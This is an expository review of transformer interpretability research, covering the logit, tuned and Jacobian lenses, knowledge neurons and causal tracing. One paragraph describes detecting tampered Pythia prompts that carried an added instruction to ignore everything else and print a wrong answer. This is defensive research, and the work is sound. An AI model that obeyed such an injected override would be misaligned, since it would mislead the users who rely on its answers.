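In May 2021, two months after GPT-Neo's release, nostalgebraist announced a notebook that tried the lens on models from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Aryaman Arora, an interpretability researcher, later summarised the results in an online discussion, saying the lens worked decently on GPT-2 at various sizes but was "basically useless" on GPT-Neo, where it returned extremely unlikely tokens at every layer before the last. It worked slightly better on the larger GPT-Neo models, where some layers were readable.

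The notebook also contained a modified lens that keeps the last transformer layer and skips only those in between:

LogitLens_ext(h) = LN(h + F_L(h)) W

Here F_L(h) is what the last layer adds when it receives h directly. nostalgebraist reported that a modified decoder helped dramatically with some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023), the fullest later test, found that keeping the last layer only partly solved the problem. In its example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, nothing readable appeared before layer 21.

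They also found a different kind of failure in BLOOM and OPT-125M, where the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token itself. On "The Space Needle is in downtown", a lens with this fault would return "downtown" at the last position in most layers. In GPT-2, by contrast, the input token was no longer the top token after one layer. GPT-Neo's unlikely tokens and BLOOM's repeated inputs may not have the same cause.

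The lens's predictions can be readable but biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged them over a large body of text and compared the result with the average of the model's final predictions. An unbiased lens would give each token the same average probability as the model does. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the gap was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, even though one model is 75 times larger than the other. This bias makes it risky to read the layers as successive stages of the model's prediction. If the lens always gives "the" too little probability at layer 10, the probability of "the" will rise in later layers whatever the text is, so the rise is not evidence that the model has inferred anything from the text.

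### Possible causes

One candidate is an oddity in GPT-Neo's embeddings. Participants in the same online discussion noticed that the 125M model's embeddings all point in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.93 between pairs of tokens (1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular). This happens because all the embeddings share a large constant offset. Their average length is 11.4 and their mean is a vector of length 11, so two embeddings have a cosine of roughly 11² / 11.4², or 0.93. Subtracting the mean lowers the average cosine similarity to 0.0024.

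A little algebra shows how this could affect the lens. GPT-Neo uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so write each token's vector as μ + d(v), where μ is the shared offset and d(v) is specific to token v. For a normalised hidden state x, the lens gives token v the logit

x · μ + x · d(v)

The first term is the same for every token, so the softmax cancels it and the offset is harmless on the output side. But hidden states also start out containing μ, because the model builds them from embeddings. Until some layer removes it, the second term includes a multiple of μ · d(v), which shifts each token's logit by an amount that depends on the token but not on the text. When participants applied the unembedding directly to GPT-2's embeddings, they almost always got the input token back, but with GPT-Neo 125M they always got the same token whatever the input.

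This would produce the kind of bias that Belrose and colleagues measured, but it is only a plausible cause. Nobody in the discussion reported the obvious test of subtracting the offset from the intermediate hidden states and running the lens again. The measurement also comes from the 125M model, while the bias figures come from the 2.7B model.

Another possible cause is drift, meaning that the model represents the same information along different directions in different layers. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by comparing the covariance matrices of hidden states, which record how the entries of the vectors vary together. In Pythia 12B, these matrices became less alike as the number of layers between them grew, and they often changed sharply at the final layer. Such a change could distort the logit lens's predictions, because the lens interprets hidden states in the final layer's coordinates.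 These results show that drift exists in Pythia, a large model, but not that it causes the lens to fail in GPT-Neo.

Another, related suspected cause is outlier dimensions, a few entries of the hidden state with far larger values or variance than the rest. Layer normalisation rescales the whole vector, so an outlier present in the middle of the network but gone by the end could distort every logit. In Pythia 12B, two such dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance from there on. In 2022 work on loading models in 8-bit precision, Dettmers and colleagues reported a transition at about 6.7 billion parameters, above which outliers affect the whole network. That transition can't explain the failures described here, because GPT-Neo-2.7B, BLOOM 560M and OPT-125M are all much smaller. The lens also works on GPT-2, which has well-documented outlier dimensions, so having them is not enough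 to break the lens, though they may still make it worse in particular models.

Keeping GPT-Neo's last layer improves the readout. This best supports the more modest claim that the last layer helps convert hidden states into the coordinates the unembedding uses.

Model family predicts failure of the lens much better than size does. GPT-2 small, GPT-Neo 125M and OPT-125M are nearly the same size and have the same depth, position encoding and layer order, but the lens works on GPT-2 small and fails on the other two. Within the GPT-Neo family, bigger models are if anything easier to read. The difference presumably comes from something about training or data, but none of these comparisons isolates the cause.

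### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected for these mismatches without first deciding which of them was to blame. Their tuned lens applies a trained transformation to the hidden state before the ordinary logit lens:

TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens(A(l) h(l) + b(l))

Each layer has its own translator, which consists of a matrix A(l) and a vector b(l). The matrix can rotate and stretch the hidden state into the final layer's coordinates. The vector represents what the later layers add on average, so it can cancel a constant offset.

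Training leaves the language model unchanged. At each layer, the translator starts as the identity, so the tuned lens initially matches the logit lens. Training then adjusts A and b to reduce the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final distribution on sample text. The target is the model's own output, not the word that comes next in the text, so a good tuned lens will show a mistake the model is about to make. A probe trained on the correct words could learn to predict them better than the model does, and its output would then reflect what the probe had learned rather than what the model predicts.

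Training takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, and the team could train a full set of translators in under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. They wanted held-out text of the kind each model had trained on, but no such set was public for GPT-2 or BLOOM, so they used the Pile for those models. Meta's validation data for OPT was also private, but a member of the OPT team helped them train a lens on it.

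They measured the results mainly by perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better.

| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Works reasonably well | Lower perplexity |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | Nothing readable before layer 21 of 32; bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers | Readable predictions in earlier layers; much lower bias |
| BLOOM 560M | Often returns the input token | Substantially lower perplexity, with or without the last layer |
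| OPT-125M | Often returns the input token | Lower perplexity |
| Pythia (up to 12B) and GPT-NeoX-20B | Higher perplexity, with more variation between models | Lower perplexity at every size |

The tuned lens also kept the last transformer layer for GPT-Neo, but not for GPT-2, OPT, Pythia or GPT-NeoX-20B, so the rows are not strictly comparable. BLOOM provides the clearest comparison because the team tested it both with and without that layer, and the translators helped in both cases.

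The tuned lens recovers sensible predictions from GPT-Neo's middle layers with a constant shift and a linear map, so the information was already there in a form that the unembedding could not decode directly. This rules out the explanation that GPT-Neo forms its predictions only at the end. The result does not show how much of the problem was offset and how much was drift, because the translators correct both at once.

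Halawi and colleagues gave models prompts with wrongly labelled examples and found that predictions decoded from earlier layers were often more accurate than the final ones, as if the later layers were copying the errors. They could not run this experiment on BLOOM or GPT-Neo because the logit lens decoded those models too poorly. With the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues found the same pattern in BLOOM 560M and in GPT-Neo at 1.3B and 2.7B, where accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the end. A researcher relying on the logit lens alone might have wrongly concluded that the effect was limited to some model families.

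They also tested whether the lens could help detect tampered prompts. They ran Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added instruction to ignore everything else and print a wrong answer. Using the sequence of predictions across layers, a standard outlier detector identified the tampered prompts almost perfectly on five tasks. But an existing method that uses the hidden state of a single middle layer did at least as well on eight of the nine, so this is weak evidence that decoding hidden states into words improves detection.

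### Whether the model uses what the lens finds

One objection to any trained lens is that it may have learned to use information the model ignores. A translator for GPT-NeoX-20B, whose hidden states have 6,144 entries, has about 38 million trainable parameters per layer. With that many parameters, it could rely on a feature that correlates with the model's output but plays no part in producing it.

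Belrose and colleagues answered with two interventions. In the first, they searched for the direction in the hidden state that most affects the tuned lens. They replaced the hidden state's component along each candidate direction with its average value and measured how much the lens's output changed. They then repeated the search among directions at right angles to those already found. Next, they made the same replacements inside the model and ran the remaining layers. If the lens had relied on irrelevant correlations, some directions would have had a large effect on the lens and little effect on the model. They found no such directions at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, where the two sets of effects had a rank correlation of 0.89.

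A direction could still matter to both the lens and the model in different ways. For example, removing it might make "dog" less likely in the lens's output and "Tuesday" less likely in the model's. The second test replaced the hidden state's components along the ten most influential directions at each layer of Pythia 160M with values from a different text, then compared the resulting changes in the lens's output and the model's output. The changes agreed more closely at later layers, and somewhat more closely for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

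These results answer the objection for the two models tested, but both are small, and neither belongs to a family in which the tuned lens succeeded where the logit lens had failed. Searching for directions one at a time takes a lot of compute, which may be why the results the team highlights stop at 410 million parameters. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B, the published argument is that the lens predicts the output well, which could be true even if the objection is correct.

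Belrose and colleagues found that the lens's decoded predictions tend to converge smoothly on the model's final prediction, as nostalgebraist had seen in GPT-2. Some of this convergence is built in, because every translator is trained to match the final prediction. They got better evidence of gradual prediction from an experiment without the lens, in which they compared each layer's update to the hidden state in Pythia 6.9B with the gradient, the direction in which the model's error would increase fastest. At every layer, the update pointed at least slightly away from the gradient, toward lower error, at least 95% of the time. The cosine similarities between updates and gradients were small, never more than 0.05 in size, but random vectors with that many dimensions would give values about a hundredth as large. Removing any single layer except the first also barely raised the model's perplexity.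 Both results suggest that layers make many small improvements to a shared prediction, and they extend this account to a model more than four times the size of GPT-2 XL.

### Steering methods across 36 models

Later work adapted these reading methods to change, or steer, a model's output, which provided a practical test of whether the original observations generalise. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on models from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

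The one based on the logit lens is DoLa, which aims to make answers more factual. It decodes the intermediate layers, selects the one whose prediction differs most from the final prediction, and scores each plausible token by

log q_final(token) − log q_early(token)

DoLa's subtraction favours tokens whose probability rose in the later layers. This should help if models add factual knowledge gradually and late, so that a true answer gains more probability in those layers than a false but common one. The original study tested DoLa only on the first generation of Meta's Llama models.

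Da Silva and colleagues ran it on ten models from seven families. On the strictest measure of TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, accuracy rose from 26% to 32% for Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% for Pythia 6.9B. It didn't improve for the other eight, and for Qwen 2 72B it fell from 44% to 39%. On a second factuality test, Pythia's score dropped from 51% to 48%. Part of the original result was also an artefact, because the first study had left out a softmax and its scores depended on answer length.

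DoLa seems to have failed in some models because, in their decoded layers, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stayed low and then spiked at the same layer, so subtracting an earlier layer did little to distinguish them. Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the assumption of gradually evolving knowledge is flawed. That may be too strong, because they read the layers with the logit lens, which would also show a late spike if a model formed its prediction gradually in other coordinates and converted it near the end. Running the tuned lens on the same models would help separate the two explanations. Either way, anyone using a method that depends on logit lens output can't assume that the pattern seen in GPT-2 or Llama 7B will hold in other models.

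The other two methods use activation patching. Both are meant to capture a task, such as naming the capital of a country, from a prompt with worked examples and then trigger it in a prompt with none. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and it is added to the hidden state at one layer. A task vector is a hidden state from the prompt with examples, and it replaces the whole hidden state at one layer. For each combination of model and task, the study tested whether the model with patching reached 90% of its accuracy with five worked examples.

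| Method | Reached 50% of five-example accuracy | Reached 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% of combinations | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% |

Size helped in that task vectors worked decently on all seven models with 13 billion parameters or more. But models with much in common could behave very differently. The study presents GPT-J as a case where task vectors work and Pythia 6.9B as one where they are unreliable, although both use rotary encoding and parallel layers and were trained on the Pile. A few heads were also not always enough to carry a task. For capital cities in Mistral 7B, function vectors had no effect until they included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and they kept improving up to 512.

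Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' depth, width, number of heads, vocabulary, activation functions and context length, and none of these predicted where a method would fail. In OLMo 7B, the late spike was present after 100 billion tokens, early in the first stage of training. It therefore can't have come from the second stage, on higher-quality text, which many recent models go through and which they had also suspected. The cause of the differences between families is as unclear for these models as it was for GPT-Neo.

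### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic proposed another way to correct the logit lens, which the company summarised in *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The tuned lens learns to predict the model's output. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, of Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead measures how a small change to a hidden state would affect the output. For one prompt, the Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of a final hidden state, at position t′, with respect to a hidden state in layer l at the same or an earlier position t. The J-lens averages these matrices over positions and about a thousand prompts:

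J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t), for t′ ≥ t

JLens(h(l)) = softmax(LN(J(l) h(l)) W)

If J(l) is the identity matrix, this method is the same as the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, a word that the model would tend to output later can score highly even if the model isn't about to output it.

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a private model. In one example, the model had to identify Mars as an unstated step before giving its colour. The J-lens's top tokens included "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens gave word fragments below about 58% of the network's depth, and "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers. The tuned lens's top token was already "red" at 38% depth and remained "red" in later layers, while "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks.

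This objection differs from the one Belrose and colleagues tested. The tuned lens may use directions that the model also uses and still fail to show the intermediate steps, because it is trained only to predict the final answer. Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the J-lens recovered the concept most reliably and the tuned lens least reliably. Gurnee and colleagues also found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came entirely from the constant b. Because b is the same for every input, low perplexity in early layers may reflect little more than which tokens are common.

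The J-lens also did better in interventions. On prompts that require an intermediate step, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate word changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction given by either of the other lenses. An effect half as large is still not negligible, although a 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describes the older lenses as largely useless for intervention. According to the survey, the J-lens works mainly on concepts that are single tokens and only in a certain range of layers. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network.

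A self-described beginner soon tried the J-lens on GPT-2 small and medium and reported in a forum post that it failed. The model's own next token ranked lower with the J-lens than with the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. More data and different settings did not reverse the result. Gurnee and colleagues had also found the J-lens to be the worst of the three methods at predicting the next token, which they attribute to its purpose, so this part of the replication conflicts less with their work than it seems to. The forum test did not measure how well the J-lens recovers intermediate concepts.

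In the same test, the J-lens also did worse at predicting the tokens one to five places further ahead, which is harder to dismiss because its definition averages over later positions. The experimenter used at most 150 sequences, compared with Anthropic's 1,000, but Gurnee and colleagues report that as few as 10 prompts were enough to beat the other lenses on Sonnet 4.5. GPT-2 may be too small to hold the intermediate concepts that make the J-lens useful, or the plain logit lens may just be hard to improve on for this model. Anthropic has released its code and test prompts, so outsiders can run the recovery test on GPT-2 XL, GPT-Neo and Pythia, where the behaviour of the older lenses is already known.

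## Tracing facts to individual neurons

A lens can show the layer at which "Seattle" becomes readable, but not which parameters supplied the word. Geva and colleagues had described MLP layers as memories, so the neurons in those layers were an obvious place to look. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* that a model expresses each fact through a handful of these neurons. They called them knowledge neurons and gave a procedure for finding them.

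They tested the procedure on the base version of BERT, which has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in total. Unlike GPT-2, BERT can use the text on both sides of the word it is predicting.

### How the method selects neurons

Dai and colleagues wrote each fact as a triple, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and turned it into a prompt with a blank, like "The capital of Ireland is ___". They took their facts from ParaRel, a dataset with several phrasings for each relation. They kept 34 relations that had at least four phrasings, which gave them 27,738 facts and about 253,000 prompts.

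For each prompt, the method scores every neuron at the position of the blank by its contribution to the correct answer. It uses integrated gradients, a general attribution technique that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017. Write w̄ for the neuron's normal activation on the prompt and P(w) for the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has activation w. The score is

Attr = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

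where P′ is the derivative of P. As α goes from 0 to 1, the neuron rises from zero to its normal activation, and the integral adds up how much each small increase helps the answer. The gradient at the normal activation alone would miss a neuron whose effect had already levelled off. In practice they approximated the integral with 20 steps.

If only one neuron changes, the integral has a simple value:

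Attr = P(w̄) − P(0)

This is the probability the model loses when that neuron is switched off. Measuring it directly takes a separate run for every neuron. Gradients take much less computation, because one backward pass gives them for many neurons at once, provided those neurons are scaled together. The search took only 13.3 seconds per fact with nine prompts, so Dai and colleagues presumably scaled neurons together. If so, their scores only approximate the effect of switching off a single neuron.

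For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored more than 20% of the highest score. From these, they kept only the neurons that appeared for more than 70% of a fact's phrasings, reasoning that neurons which respond to grammar or particular words would drop out as the wording changed. For each relation, they raised or lowered the 70% threshold until its facts had between two and five neurons on average. The final average was 4.13, so the finding that a fact depends on about four neurons is partly a result of how they set the threshold. Most of these neurons were in BERT's top layers.

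The filter removes neurons that depend on one phrasing, but it would not remove a neuron that helps with every fact. Dai and colleagues checked for this by counting the neurons that pairs of facts shared. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. When they selected neurons by activation level instead, the averages were 2.85 and 1.92.

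### Suppressing, amplifying and editing the neurons

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. For neurons selected by activation, the probability fell in both tests, by 1.47% and 1.27%. These changes are relative, so a 29% cut lowers a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36, and the correct answer may well still be the most probable.

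The suppression result is also partly guaranteed by the method, which selects neurons whose removal should lower the probability of the answer. In a more independent test, Dai and colleagues collected web passages through Bing and masked the answer. The knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer, 0.019 on passages that mentioned only the subject, and −0.018 on random text. For the Dublin fact, activation was high on "___ is the capital and largest city of Ireland" and much lower on a passage that recommended Dublin as a destination in Ireland. The neurons therefore respond to more than the two names occurring together, though they might be responding to the word "capital".

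To update a fact, they changed the value vector v of each of its neurons, the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream when active:

v ← v − t + 8t′

Here t is the embedding of the old answer and t′ is the embedding of the new one. The test covered ten facts per relation and excluded neurons that many facts of the same relation shared. BERT's answer changed in 48.5% of cases, and the intended new answer became its top prediction in 34.4%. When the same number of random neurons were edited, these rates were 4.7% and 0%.

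They also tried to erase whole relations that often involve personal information. For each relation, they took the 20 knowledge neurons that appeared most often among its facts and set their value vectors to zero.

| Relation erased | Perplexity on that relation | Perplexity on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | 120.3 → 121.6 |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | 143.6 → 149.5 |
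| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | 120.1 → 125.3 |
| Work location | 58 → 140 | 138.0 → 151.9 |

The operation mainly damaged predictions of the intended relation, but "erasing" overstates the effect. BERT still predicted citizenship better after the operation than it had predicted the other relations beforehand. Its perplexity on birthplaces and occupations was very high from the start, so there was little knowledge of them to erase. Dai and colleagues presented both editing studies as preliminary.

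### The method on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

EleutherAI published a reimplementation of the method, which Meng and colleagues used on GPT-2 XL as one of the baselines for their own editing method, ROME. With the default settings, the search narrows the neurons to about 1,000 and then to 10 or fewer. As in BERT, the edit adds scaled word embeddings to those neurons' weights.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (2022) tests its editing method, ROME, on 7,500 false statements, such as the claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. An edit counts as effective if it makes the false answer more probable than the true one.

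| Measure on GPT-2 XL | No edit | Knowledge-neuron edit |
|---|---|---|
| New answer more probable than the true one | 22.2% | 28.7% |
| Same measure on rephrased prompts | 24.7% | 28.0% |
| True answer still more probable for similar subjects | 78.1% | 72.9% |
| Overall score (harmonic mean of the above) | 30.5 | 35.6 |
| Fluency (lower for repetitive text) | 626.6 | 570.4 |

The edits raised the success rate by 6.5 percentage points, but did almost as much harm to facts about similar subjects. ROME's overall score was 89.2. The BERT edits had also met a stricter standard, since the new answer had to be more probable than every other word, not just the old answer.

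The method may have transferred so badly for several reasons. The code's default settings may not suit GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons. The method may also have been applied at the wrong token. In BERT it examines neurons at the blank, and the equivalent in GPT-2 is the last token of the prompt. But causal tracing experiments by Meng and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 XL's MLPs matter most earlier, at the last token of the subject. The group also applied integrated gradients to whole hidden states, and the scores were scattered, with no special role for that token.

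Meng and colleagues did not run knowledge-neuron editing on GPT-J, so their comparison shows that the method failed to transfer to a different architecture and task, but not whether it gets worse with size. Yao and colleagues tested it on GPT-J in 2023, and *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) quotes their results. Edits succeeded 11.34% of the time on a question-answering benchmark and 1.66% on the counterfactual benchmark. For T5-XL, a model of about 3 billion parameters that reads its prompt in both directions as BERT does, the rates were 22.51% and 47.86%. This difference is consistent with architecture mattering, but the two models also differ in size and training. The GPT-J rates can't be compared with the 28.7% for GPT-2 XL because the measures of success differ.

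### Neurons for grammar

Niu and colleagues questioned whether the content of these neurons counts as knowledge. They ran the same search, with the same thresholds, on grammar instead of facts, using BERT, the smallest GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 7B. They took their examples from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses".

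In BERT, the search found the same tenth-layer neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and one in the eleventh layer for most nouns paired with "this" or "that". It found neither neuron for nouns of the opposite number. Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "two", "both" and "several", which were not used in the search, and raised that of most singular words.

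By the standards of Dai and colleagues, grammatical number is therefore as localised as a fact. To compare the two more directly, Niu and colleagues scaled each prompt's neuron scores to a vector of length one, put the n vectors into a matrix, and computed

R² = (σ₁² − 1) / (n − 1)

where σ₁ is the matrix's largest singular value. R² is 1 if every prompt gives the same pattern of scores and 0 if the patterns are all perpendicular. Grammar and facts had values in the same range, and both kinds of neuron were concentrated in the top layers.

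But suppressing the grammar neurons rarely changed which form BERT preferred, reversing at most 5.2% of its choices. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more common with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons encode "token expression patterns", or regularities in how words tend to appear together. These often resemble a grammatical category or a fact without matching it exactly.

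The grammar result is good evidence that the search isn't specific to facts. It is weaker evidence that the neurons hold no factual information, since an MLP layer could store both factual and grammatical patterns.

### Whether the critique reaches whole-layer editing

ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP layer as one memory and changes the whole matrix rather than single neurons, so the criticism that editing a few neurons seldom changes the answer doesn't apply to it. Niu and colleagues themselves found that ROME succeeded on 96% to 100% of direct edits in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B.

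They object that ROME's edits don't spread as a change in knowledge should. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After an edit that made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. In larger tests, the edits also scored much lower on reversed facts and synonyms than on the edited statements themselves.

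The reversal test is weaker evidence against ROME than it appears, because Meng and colleagues had already said that the associations run in one direction and that reversing a fact requires a second edit. ROME uses the model's internal representation of the subject to find where to write, so an edit to "toothache" could also easily miss "tooth pain". A harder case for ROME keeps the subject and changes the form of the answer. For example, if an edit makes linguistics the field of the philosopher Anaxagoras, the model should also call him a linguist. Failures here suggest that the edit attached a word to a name and changed little else.

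The best reply to Niu and colleagues distinguishes storing a fact from knowing it in the philosophical sense. A printed encyclopedia stores the capital of Canada even though changing one entry leaves every other page as it was. MLP weights could likewise store information that factual answers depend on, in a form that doesn't work in reverse or cover synonyms. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), which constructs MLPs for storing facts, still describes the neuron studies and the later editing work as strong evidence that MLPs are a locus of factual storage. This reply defends a weaker claim than the original, since it gives up the idea that a few neurons contain the fact.

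More recent evidence suggests that facts are stored across several layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for the layers that must process a subject before the model can answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first found the earliest layer after which they could freeze the hidden states for "Angela Merkel" and still get "German". Below that point, they skipped as many layers as possible, filling the gaps with hidden states from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the answer switched to "English", they had skipped too many layers.

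For most facts they needed several layers, often with gaps between them. A second, deeper set of layers usually also worked. This second set was found through intervention, so it may do little in normal use, but such redundancy could explain why suppressing a few neurons lowers an answer's probability without removing the answer. It also makes a successful edit weaker evidence of a fact's location. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit can work by changing a necessary step in the computation, wherever the fact is stored.

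### How neurons change with size

None of these experiments tracks neurons across a controlled range of model sizes. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared neurons in OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, though they studied what activates a neuron rather than facts. They could tell exactly which neurons were inactive because OPT uses the ReLU function, and they could run even the largest model on a single GPU by loading one layer at a time.

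In the first half of each network, many neurons were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of more than 20 million tokens. In some layers of the 66B model, over 70% were dead, although a few of these may respond to text too rare to appear in the sample. Larger models generally had more dead neurons, and their remaining early neurons responded to fewer tokens. The 350M model did not fit this second pattern.

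Many of the active early neurons were token detectors. Voita and colleagues defined these as neurons that respond almost always to one to five particular tokens and almost never to anything else. The 66B model had 5,351 of them. One in layer 5 detected various spellings of "weather", promoted words such as "patterns" and "conditions", and lowered the score of "weather" itself. More than 80% of the detectors pushed the residual stream away from their trigger, apparently to clear the current word as the model prepared the next one.

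Some neurons become more specialised as models grow, but these are in the early layers and respond to words and short phrases. The knowledge neurons in BERT were mostly near the top, and OPT's upper layers had no comparable sparsity. Voita and colleagues suggest that there are too many fine-grained concepts for each to have its own neuron. They allow for a few exceptions in higher layers, citing BERT's knowledge neurons as an example, but they did not search OPT for knowledge neurons. They also found neurons that respond only to a token's position in the text, especially in the smaller models, which doesn't fit the account of MLPs as memories for textual patterns.

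### Knowledge neurons in work since 2025

Researchers still use the idea, often for something broader than facts. In *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, Sato and Takagi (2025) looked for neurons tied to objects in photographs, using a version of MiniGPT-4 that contains Llama-2 7B. They removed an object from each photograph, recorded which neurons changed, and filtered these by their gradients. Adding noise to the selected neurons often made the object disappear from the caption, and it disrupted other objects less than one of the two older methods they compared. The study used only 90 samples, and recognising an object in a photograph is quite different from recalling a fact. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) uses the original attribution method to find neurons linked to knowledge about social bias, then strengthens them to make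 the model less biased. This can work whether or not the neurons store knowledge, as long as they influence the output.

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, argues that the method detects only influence. A replication on 20 prompts in the last layer of GPT-2 small found much the same neurons for nearly every fact, and eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 prompts. Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh concludes that these neurons adjust predictions in general and that the facts arrive from earlier layers through attention.

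The rise is odd, because a positive score should mean that the neuron helps the answer. Either the neurons interact strongly, or the ranking included some with negative effects. The test also covers only one layer of one small model. Balogh extends the conclusion to ROME, but ROME edits a middle layer. The tightly linked group of neurons in GPT-2 small's last layer had no counterpart in the other eleven layers. Balogh leaves open whether the explanation applies to BERT. It could, since BERT's knowledge neurons are also mostly in the top layers, but facts with different relations shared almost none of those neurons, which is evidence against it.

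## Restoring hidden states to find where facts are recalled

Dai and colleagues searched for facts in individual neurons, which they ranked using gradients. Meng and colleagues instead intervened on a larger unit, the whole hidden state of one token after one layer. Their method, causal tracing, damages the model's information about the subject of a prompt, restores one undamaged hidden state, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. It adapts the mediation analysis that Vig and colleagues had used to study gender bias. Meng and colleagues applied it to five models, from GPT-2 Medium to GPT-NeoX-20B.

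### Three runs on one prompt

A trace of "The Space Needle is in downtown" requires three kinds of run.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally while hooks save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space" and "Needle" before the first layer. The model then continues as usual, with little idea of what the subject is.
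3. In the restored run, the embeddings have the same noise, but at one token and one layer a hook replaces the hidden state with the one saved from the clean run. The later layers process this mixture without further interference.

The noise rule is

h_i(0) ← h_i(0) + ε, with ε ~ N(0, ν) and ν = 3σ

for each subject token i, where σ is the standard deviation of token embeddings over a sample of text. Meng and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten samples of noise for each prompt and averaged the results.

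Write P(o) for the probability of the correct answer o in the clean run, P\*(o) for its probability in the corrupted run, and P\*(o | clean h) for its probability when one clean state h is back in place. The total effect of the corruption and the indirect effect of the state are

TE = P(o) − P\*(o)

IE = P\*(o | clean h) − P\*(o)

As an invented example, suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 60% in the clean run and 10% in the corrupted run. The total effect is 50 percentage points. If restoring the state of "Needle" after layer 15 raises the probability to 35%, its indirect effect is 25 points, half of what the noise removed. If restoring the state of "in" after the same layer raises it only to 11%, its indirect effect is 1 point. The experimenter repeats the third run for every combination of token and layer and plots the results as a grid. With six tokens and 48 layers, this takes 288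 runs.

*recall and regurgitation in gpt2*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports that in a similar prompt about the Eiffel Tower, adding noise to "Eiffel" lowered the probability of "Paris" from about 0.93 to about 0.1. Arora (2023), in *Causal Tracing (ROME)*, reimplemented the method in a public notebook to reproduce the first example from the original work.

Restoring the last token's final hidden state always brings back the full clean probability, so that part of every grid is predictable. An effect halfway through the network, several tokens before the answer, is more informative. Even there, a high indirect effect shows only that restoring the state is enough to recover some of the correct answer's probability in a corrupted run. The model might not need that state in a clean run.

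### The early site in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues ran the method on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly. To select them, they had the model continue factual prompts and kept those where it generated the right object before any other capitalised word. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% in the corrupted run. They call this difference the total effect and report it as 18.6 percentage points.

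In the middle of the network, restoring the state at the last token of the subject after layer 15, counting from zero, had the largest average effect. It raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the total effect. The researchers called the region around this state the early site, to distinguish it from a late site they had expected, in the last layers at the end of the prompt. An appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0% at layer 15, which would make the effect only about 6.5 points. The same appendix also gives 15.0% for a separate experiment on MLP outputs, where it fits the other figures, so the layer 15 figure may be a copying error.

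Individual facts also differed from the average. Choosing the best layer at the last subject token separately for each prompt gave an average restored probability of 19.5%, an effect of about 11 percentage points. Sometimes a different token mattered most. For the maker of Windows Media Player, it was "Windows". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it was "Madame", presumably because the title was enough to suggest France. In a prompt about a musician's instrument, no part of the name stood out, and GPT-2 XL seemed to predict "piano" from the word "performing".

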